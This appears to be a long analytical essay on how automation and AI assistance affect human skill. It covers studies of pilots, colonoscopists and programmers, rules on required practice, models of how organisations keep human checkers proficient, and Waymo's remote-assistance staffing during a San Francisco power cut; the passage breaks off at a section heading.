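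Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times.

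An older experiment found a similar split. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and ability to do mental calculations had declined markedly.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of their pilots, so nobody knows how well they once navigated by beacon, though all recalled thorough training in it. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suspect that pilots who daydream while the computer navigates let the skill fade. But distractible pilots may simply have navigated worse that day because they weren't paying attention, rather than because they had lost the skill.

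*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that long-haul airline pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately by hand than short-haul pilots. The study had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets fly an instrument approach by hand, without guidance bars, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school did.

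Both findings can be true, because Casner and colleagues counted large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation. A pilot who drifts slightly further from the centre line than last year will have a worse average but may never make an error large enough to be counted. Casner and colleagues also noticed some rustiness in hand flying, and with only 16 pilots they had little chance of detecting a modest effect of practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not test navigation or diagnosis.

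Most likely, pilots' hand control becomes less precise without practice but stays usable, while their ability to keep track of a flight and sort out odd readings can decline enough to be dangerous. It is harder to say how much of this is due to automation, because long-haul pilots land so seldom that they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

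### Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

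Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Whether doctors used the software depended on the date, so the researchers could also measure how they performed without it. They compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

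Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. This explanation sounds more like reduced effort than lost skill. But the Polish doctors could see when the software was off, so any drop in effort must have become a habit that continued when they worked without it.

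The patients may also have changed. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the software to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had the procedure.

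In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors with more patients waiting might inspect it faster and miss more, even if their skills had not changed.

The results from the days with AI also give reason for doubt. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, yet in Poland the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months before. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain this. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not fall,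 so the doctors were probably not missing many more of the most dangerous growths.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no decline. It followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients seen with it to 2,356 similar patients seen without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

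This is reassuring about three years of mixed use, but all the doctors worked in both kinds of room, so the study had no comparison group that never used AI. The strong doctors might have improved as much or more without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomed the results but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software.

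In February 2026 the journal published an exchange about a different pattern in the same data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and Okumura argued that software that mainly helps with small, subtle growths would make little difference to finding them. The two groups of patients had therefore probably differed in some way the matching missed.

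That is plausible, since a growth of that size is hard to miss. But if the matching failed for cancers, it may have failed for adenomas too, which weakens the study's comparisons between rooms. This problem matters less for the trend within the rooms without AI, which is the evidence against deskilling.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, is the closest so far to a proper test. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the more experienced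 doctors were measurably better or worse afterwards than before.

| Study | Doctors | Use of AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | About 3 months | Adenomas: 28.4% before, 22.4% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | No novices | 3 years | Strong detectors improved, others unchanged |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 100 to 312 procedures each | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
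| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 69 to 107 procedures each | Polyps of 5 mm or more: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Norwegian study also lacked a group that never used AI. Its less experienced doctors were still learning, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The study would also have missed a decline confined to the smallest polyps.

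The evidence that AI has deskilled colonoscopists is weak. But these doctors still steered the camera and inspected the whole bowel themselves, so they kept practising even with the software on. Pilots whose computers do all the navigating and programmers whose AI writes all the code don't get that practice.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether using AI keeps people from acquiring a skill. They asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. The developers had up to 35 minutes, were told to work as fast as they could, and then took a quiz without AI.

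Developers who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. Developers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the group without AI how the library worked. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

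Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
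| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so thinking about the code seems to be what matters. But these groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. Better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

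The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were experienced programmers learning something new, and they had less reason to learn it than if their jobs had depended on it.

Experiments that assign people different types of help give better evidence about cause, and Fan's review describes a large one. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practice mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam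 than students who had practiced without AI.

Two of the 2026 experiments that Fan reviews had opposite overall results. Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants, found that AI help harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an AI assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to write text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

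AI can also teach physical skills. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot. Software showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, but they made every stitch themselves. They still did better than other trainees when tested without the guidance.

These results suggest that AI help tends to prevent learning when it supplies the answer, but does so much less when the learner still has to work the answer out. Unfortunately, people at work often want AI to supply the answer.

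### People who never did the work by hand

Most of the reassuring evidence on retention comes from people who first learned to do the work by hand, so it does little to answer Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings on hand flying depend on pilots mastering it first, and might not hold if training emphasized it less. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

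Evidence on people who learn with AI from the start is only beginning to appear. Fan cites an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores later fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which suggests that many were getting answers from AI without learning how to work them out. Other things changed for students in those years, so the timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible.

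*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of programmers practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with heavy use of AI. The paper says this does not show that AI caused the difference. Rinta-Kahila forecasts that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. Fan found no large-scale study that follows individual users of general-purpose assistants and then tests what they can do without them.

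In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, with no figures on how patients fared. The outcome also depended on the new methods improving until surgeons could use them to treat the complications. Until an automated system can be used to fix its own failures, somebody still needs the old skill, and the people who learned it by hand will eventually retire.

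## What training and required practice achieve

Employers can use training and regular practice to try to restore a lost skill or teach a missing one, but the results depend on the skill.

Hand control is the easiest skill to train, because an instructor can set up a manoeuvre in a simulator and have the pilot repeat it until they fly it well. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert to airlines, lists manoeuvres that the agency had recently added to required training. They include flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings, preventing and recovering from stalls, and recovering from upsets, in which the aircraft reaches an abnormal angle or speed. The crew of Air France 447 faced all three problems.

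Monitoring is harder to teach. *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides from about 2014, calls monitoring the hardest and most persistent problem in the cockpit and says airlines do little to train it. According to the slides, airlines also cut classroom teaching and relied more on written procedures as cockpit automation grew more complex. Pilots therefore learned which steps to follow but not how the automation worked. Teaching people a system's limits is worthwhile, but Trent Victor's test-track experiment suggests it will not always get them to step in.

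Diagnosis also needs more than repetition, because the same fault can look different each time.

### Emergencies that pilots have not rehearsed

In 2013, Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a simulator test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies arose in ways that training did not usually cover, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, a weakness that testing only the familiar versions would have missed.

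Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. Dutch researchers tested this approach with 20 airline pilots in a study published in 2018. The pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light propeller aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and mostly repeated the same runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers varied the type of failure, its timing and the wind. Each group practised for about half an hour.

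The pilots then took off from a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, a combination neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in flight.

That is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but the benefit did not extend to every surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed, a fault unrelated to the practised failures, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified it. The training seems to have taught pilots how engines, rudder and speed interact, rather than how to diagnose faults in general. The researchers tested everyone the same day, so they could not tell how long the benefit would last.

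Bainbridge pointed out that instructors cannot rehearse a fault nobody has foreseen. A simulator can create some surprise, and pilots in the Dutch experiment rated their surprise at around the middle of a five-point scale. But they were expecting malfunctions and knew a crash would not hurt them.

Startle may be harder to reduce through training. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, found that pilots with stronger startle responses reacted more slowly to sounds in a second task. One remedy is a short routine pilots can do before they understand the problem. Cristian Mandu, an airline captain and examiner who researches the subject, says in Halldale's *The Missing Pillar* that pilots recover much faster when an emergency has a "memory item", a set of first steps they know by heart. Because most emergencies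 don't have a memory item, he proposes a universal one.

The Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar routine that crews learned from a briefing and an hour in the simulator. They put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80% and levelled the wings before working out what was wrong. Mandu's claim is based on his own observations, but the idea suits a case like Air France 447, where the crew at first only needed to hold the nose angle and thrust roughly steady.

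Leonidov's *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (2025) says that upset recovery has been mandatory in airline training since 2019. Leonidov counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which commercial jets went out of control. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. The count supports the need for training, but it doesn't show whether the training works because it doesn't compare the years before and after 2019.

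### Rules on recent practice

Some regulators require operators to keep practising after they qualify. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses* sets the minimum for reactor operators and *Pilot qualification* sets it for airline pilots. The table gives the rules as of July 2026.

| Operator | Minimum recent practice | Regular test | Way back after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
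| US power-reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter | Operating test every year | 40 hours on shift under supervision |
| US airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days, in that type of aircraft or a simulator | Proficiency check every year | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including a simulated engine failure |
| Private driver of an automated car | None | None | None |

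A reactor operator can complete the required shifts without anything going wrong, so the shifts alone are poor preparation for an emergency. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) notes that operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator if necessary.

The rule for pilots sets a minimum number of take-offs and landings but no minimum for hand flying during the rest of the flight. Leonidov adds that annual checks usually test manual skill briefly, as part of a larger scenario.

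Drivers get much less preparation than pilots, though they may have only seconds to act. According to the NASA slides, drivers can't be selected the way airlines select pilots, and there is little opportunity to train them. A rule requiring practice would also be unpopular with people who bought the car so that they could drive less.

US regulators have tried to get pilots to fly by hand more often without requiring it. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an alert from January 2013, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to promote hand flying. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand and had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient without it.

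In its 2017 alert, the FAA encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allowed, and possibly whole flights. It advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number. This advice is reasonable because a quota could lead a tired crew to switch off the autopilot in bad weather. But without a quota or a count of hand-flown hours, an airline can endorse hand flying without changing how much its pilots do.

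European rules leave airlines similar freedom. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, still only recommends hand flying. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practising with passengers aboard, and wants airlines to use flight data to check whether hand flying leads to larger deviations.

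By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has loosened its practice requirements for operators at some new reactors. Its new rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They create a category of plants that, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, meet the safety criteria without relying on human action. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets no fixed minimum number of shifts for operators at these plants, and the plants write their own programmes for keeping operators proficient. This makes sense if the reactor really can stay safe without human action, since the operator is then no longer the backup.

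The older rules may change too. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a February 2026 presentation, listed them for revision, but the shift minimum was still in force in July.

### How much practice is enough

Nobody has established the number that an evidence-based quota would need. Leonidov offers a simple formula in which skill fades exponentially without practice:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) e^(−*λt*)

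Here *R*(*t*) is the skill left after time *t*, and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. If pilots lost 30% of a mental skill in four months, they would take about two and a half months to fall to 80% of their original level, which is Leonidov's minimum. But Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues' 2014 study, which tested its pilots only once and so could not have measured a loss over four months.

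*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates 100 agents who can delegate work to AI. Requiring the agents to work without AI one day in five raised their long-run capability by 92%, from about 0.16 to 0.305. Requiring two days in five raised it to 0.528. The paper compares this requirement to the FAA's alerts on manual flying, but those alerts are voluntary. The simulation illustrates how required practice might help, but it doesn't show how many days a real worker needs.

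*The Institutional Window* (2026) reaches an awkward conclusion about reliable AI. It models people who learn only from cases that the AI would get wrong. To keep their skill constant, they must work on at least this share of cases themselves:

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

In this formula, *γ* is the rate at which skill fades, *φ* is the rate at which people learn, and *π* is the share of cases in which the AI fails. Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, they must do half the work themselves. If it fails in 1%, they must do 91%, which removes most of the benefit of having the AI.

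The assumption about learning is too strong for many jobs. A pilot who lands by hand in good weather is practising, even though the autopilot could have landed the plane. The model fits better in jobs where routine cases teach little and the skill is recognising rare exceptions.

### Why an organisation lets skill lapse

The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, ask why an organisation that understands all this might still let its people's skill fade. In their example, staff review changes to important software with an automated checker. If the checker is mediocre, skilled reviewers catch many errors it misses, so practising without it is useful every day. If the checker is excellent, reviewers with hardly any skill catch nearly everything while it is working.

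Skill then matters mainly during outages. Practice costs money and slows the work every day, while outages are occasional, so the organisation cuts it back. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because that is cheapest.

Gan and Gan use signal detection theory to work this out. They treat skill and the checker as separate sources of evidence that add up:

*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

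Here *d′* is how well the reviewers can tell errors from good work, *K* is their trained skill, and *G* is the checker's contribution, which is zero in an outage. The 0.25 is what people can do without training. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of good work, the share of errors they catch is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of *d′* − 1.645.

In the formula, skill improves detection less when the checker is better. With the weakest checker in the example (*G* = 2.25), raising skill from zero to 5.12 raises detection from 47% to 87%. With the strongest (*G* = 16), the same increase raises detection from 99.1% to 99.9%. Gan and Gan then calculated how much practice an organisation would keep if it bore all the harm from missed errors, and what would happen when the checker failed after working for a long time.

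| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | At the start of an outage | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates in these illustrations rather than measuring them, and they acknowledge that no existing study isolates the mechanism. The results of the Polish colonoscopy study they cite may reflect a change in patients. The drop would be smaller in a task where skill hardly fades, or where cheap training replaces the lost practice.

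The strongest checker is still the best choice on average in this example. Over a long run that includes outages, its users miss 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for users of the weakest. Letting skill lapse can therefore be sensible if mistakes during an outage are tolerable, but not if one such mistake could be catastrophic or an attacker can wait for the outage.

An organisation could instead require reviewers to detect at least half of all errors when an outage begins. In the example, this requirement adds about 15% to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. The organisation could also tell reviewers to be more suspicious during an outage. If reviewers who normally use the strongest checker wrongly flag 20% of good work instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5%. Pausing the work or keeping a second checker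 might be cheaper still.

### Holding a reserve

Promising to retrain people after the checker fails does not help with the decisions they must make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a task that requires a skill level of 1. Staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to count. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, they must start with

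1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

So on the first day, the organisation needs 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods, the organisation would need more than twice the required level. The reserve can be smaller if working through the outage keeps people in practice, if trainees are already due to qualify, or if qualified help can arrive sooner. The 10% loss and the four periods are invented, as are the detection rates.

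An employer could measure the real values by planting errors, as in security screening, and testing staff with the checker off. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would show whether staff were far below the required level, but would be too small to detect the skill lost in one period. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervision for anyone who falls behind. They would set the minimum by how many errors people must catch rather than by hours worked.

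### Who pays for the practice

Practice reduces the employer's output now, while some of the benefit may go to others. In Gan and Gan's example with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors detects 23% of those errors when an outage begins, compared with 50% for one that bears all of the harm. Making organisations liable for the harm would narrow that gap, but a fully liable organisation would still let skill lapse if that were the cheapest option.

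Workers have their own reasons to want practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), by Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai, models a firm whose employees can leave for jobs that build more skill. A firm that gives nearly all the work to AI may therefore struggle to keep people. But employees' ability to leave could also discourage a firm from paying for practice, since they can take the skill to a competitor.

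Insurers could charge lower premiums to firms that preserve their staff's skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that extra insurance for AI liability will not reward these firms unless insurers inspect how people work alongside the AI. If every firm in a class pays the same premium, a firm that keeps its staff in practice bears the cost of that practice without getting a discount.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a manual fallback counts only if a firm staffs it, keeps the staff competent and practises it often enough. Inspectors would therefore need to check these things as well as the written plan. A firm that has let the manual process disappear should treat the loss as a serious finding and arrange another way to keep the service running or wind it down.

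## How many machines one person can supervise

Wages and practice cost less per machine when each operator supervises many machines. Researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise at once fan-out. The basic formula for fan-out uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can run unaided before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person takes to restore acceptable performance.

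Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, a person can use those nine minutes to help nine other robots for a minute each. The fan-out, or number of robots one person can operate at once, is therefore 10. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, contrast a car, which a driver can hardly neglect, with a factory robot that runs for days or months after a day of setup. The fan-out is about one for the car and very high for the factory robot.

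### Why the formula gives an upper limit

The formula assumes that robots need help in turn and that the person loses no time switching between them. But interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, working out what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots, so interaction time grows with the size of the team.

People also leave machines alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by measuring how long simulated robots kept going on their own. This estimate was too high because users often stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or did not trust it with long trips and gave it only short ones.

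Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits a minute before getting its minute of help, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or has lost situation awareness and has not noticed that it needs help.

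Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated attack drones for two half-hour sessions. Delay from failing to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds from queueing. Including these delays lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

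Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. The operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the experiment shows how help with planning can distract an operator from monitoring.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Because each car automatically alerts an agent when it needs help, Waymo should avoid most of the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found. But the agent starts each call without having seen what led up to it.

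Whether 43 cars is too many depends on how often they call and how long each call lasts. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If Waymo kept its agents within that limit, they could give each car an average of up to 59 seconds of help per hour, day and night. The table converts this time into calls, using the 4 million miles that Waymo said its cars drove each week.

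| Average length of a call | Calls per car per hour | Miles driven per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2.0 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 0.5 | 16 |

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that a car's call to an agent typically lasts "only seconds". Its staffing would therefore be enough whether each car called every mile or two or hardly ever, so the number of cars per agent is a poor measure of how well the cars drive themselves. Outsiders would need the call rate to judge that, but none of the seven companies Markey asked would disclose it.

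Waymo said its cars now make fewer requests for help per mile and resolve the "vast majority" of them themselves before an agent answers. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows a change in what the cars need help with, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

Waymo's agents also share requests, which greatly reduces waiting. Suppose calls last 30 seconds on average and arrive at random, and agents are busy 70% of the time. In a standard queueing model, if each agent handled only their own 43 cars, requests would wait 70 seconds on average. If all 70 agents took requests from one queue, only about one request in 300 would wait at all. Waymo's real pools are smaller, because it sends each request only to agents with the right certification. The model also assumes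 that cars need help independently of one another.

### Delays, licences and wrong answers

Markey's office was also concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Typical one-way delays from car to agent ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

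Latency is a much stronger objection to remote driving than to remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 5 metres in that time. Nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Waymo says an answer takes seconds on average, including the agent's thinking time, so the extra tenth of a second when the agent is in the Philippines adds little.

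About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies where a substantial share of agents have no US licence. It says it trains them in US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. Overseas staffing does not explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because the agent who gave it was in Novi, Michigan, according to the NTSB. It is still reasonable to want agents to pass a test on the rules they interpret.

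The companies reply that the car stays in control and can reject bad advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow an agent's suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with what their sensors detect, including when the agent was looking at an old image.

The car's ability to reject a person's guidance is a good safeguard against a suggested path that would cause a collision. It is much weaker when the car has asked a question because it cannot interpret the scene. This happened in Austin, so the car had little basis for rejecting the answer. Bainbridge thought people could not check a computer that knew more than they did, and the car had the same difficulty checking a person. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that such mistakes seldom hurt anyone. The company could have two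 agents answer each question about school buses, but this would double the staff time those questions take.

### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

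A pool of agents can fall behind within minutes when requests surge. In an invented example, 70 agents handling 30-second calls can answer at most 140 requests a minute. If they are normally busy 70% of the time, they receive 98. If requests doubled to 196, the backlog would grow by 56 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 560 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait another four minutes. Any pool of agents has a similar limit, even if it normally has some spare capacity.

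Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stoppages, because only 829 Waymos drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That is an average of about two stoppages per car.

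People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at a substation.

The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost immediately, but the city's emergency staff also had to wait. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, the city's emergency director told the hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

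Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the staffing and the hotline, but the software's requests for confirmation created the demand. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

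More agents might not have cleared every jam. Some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS pointed out, so somebody had to decide which car should move first. An agent who answers one car's question and then moves to a car across town would struggle to do that. Cars at a blocked junction depend on each other, but fan-out calculations usually treat machines as independent.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This lengthens neglect time in the formula, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so it is safe only if the cars' own judgement was usually right when they asked for a check. Zoox instead tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer available limits demand on the agents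 and loses the company fares, but it is safer to leave people without a ride than stuck in a junction.

### One pilot in the cruise

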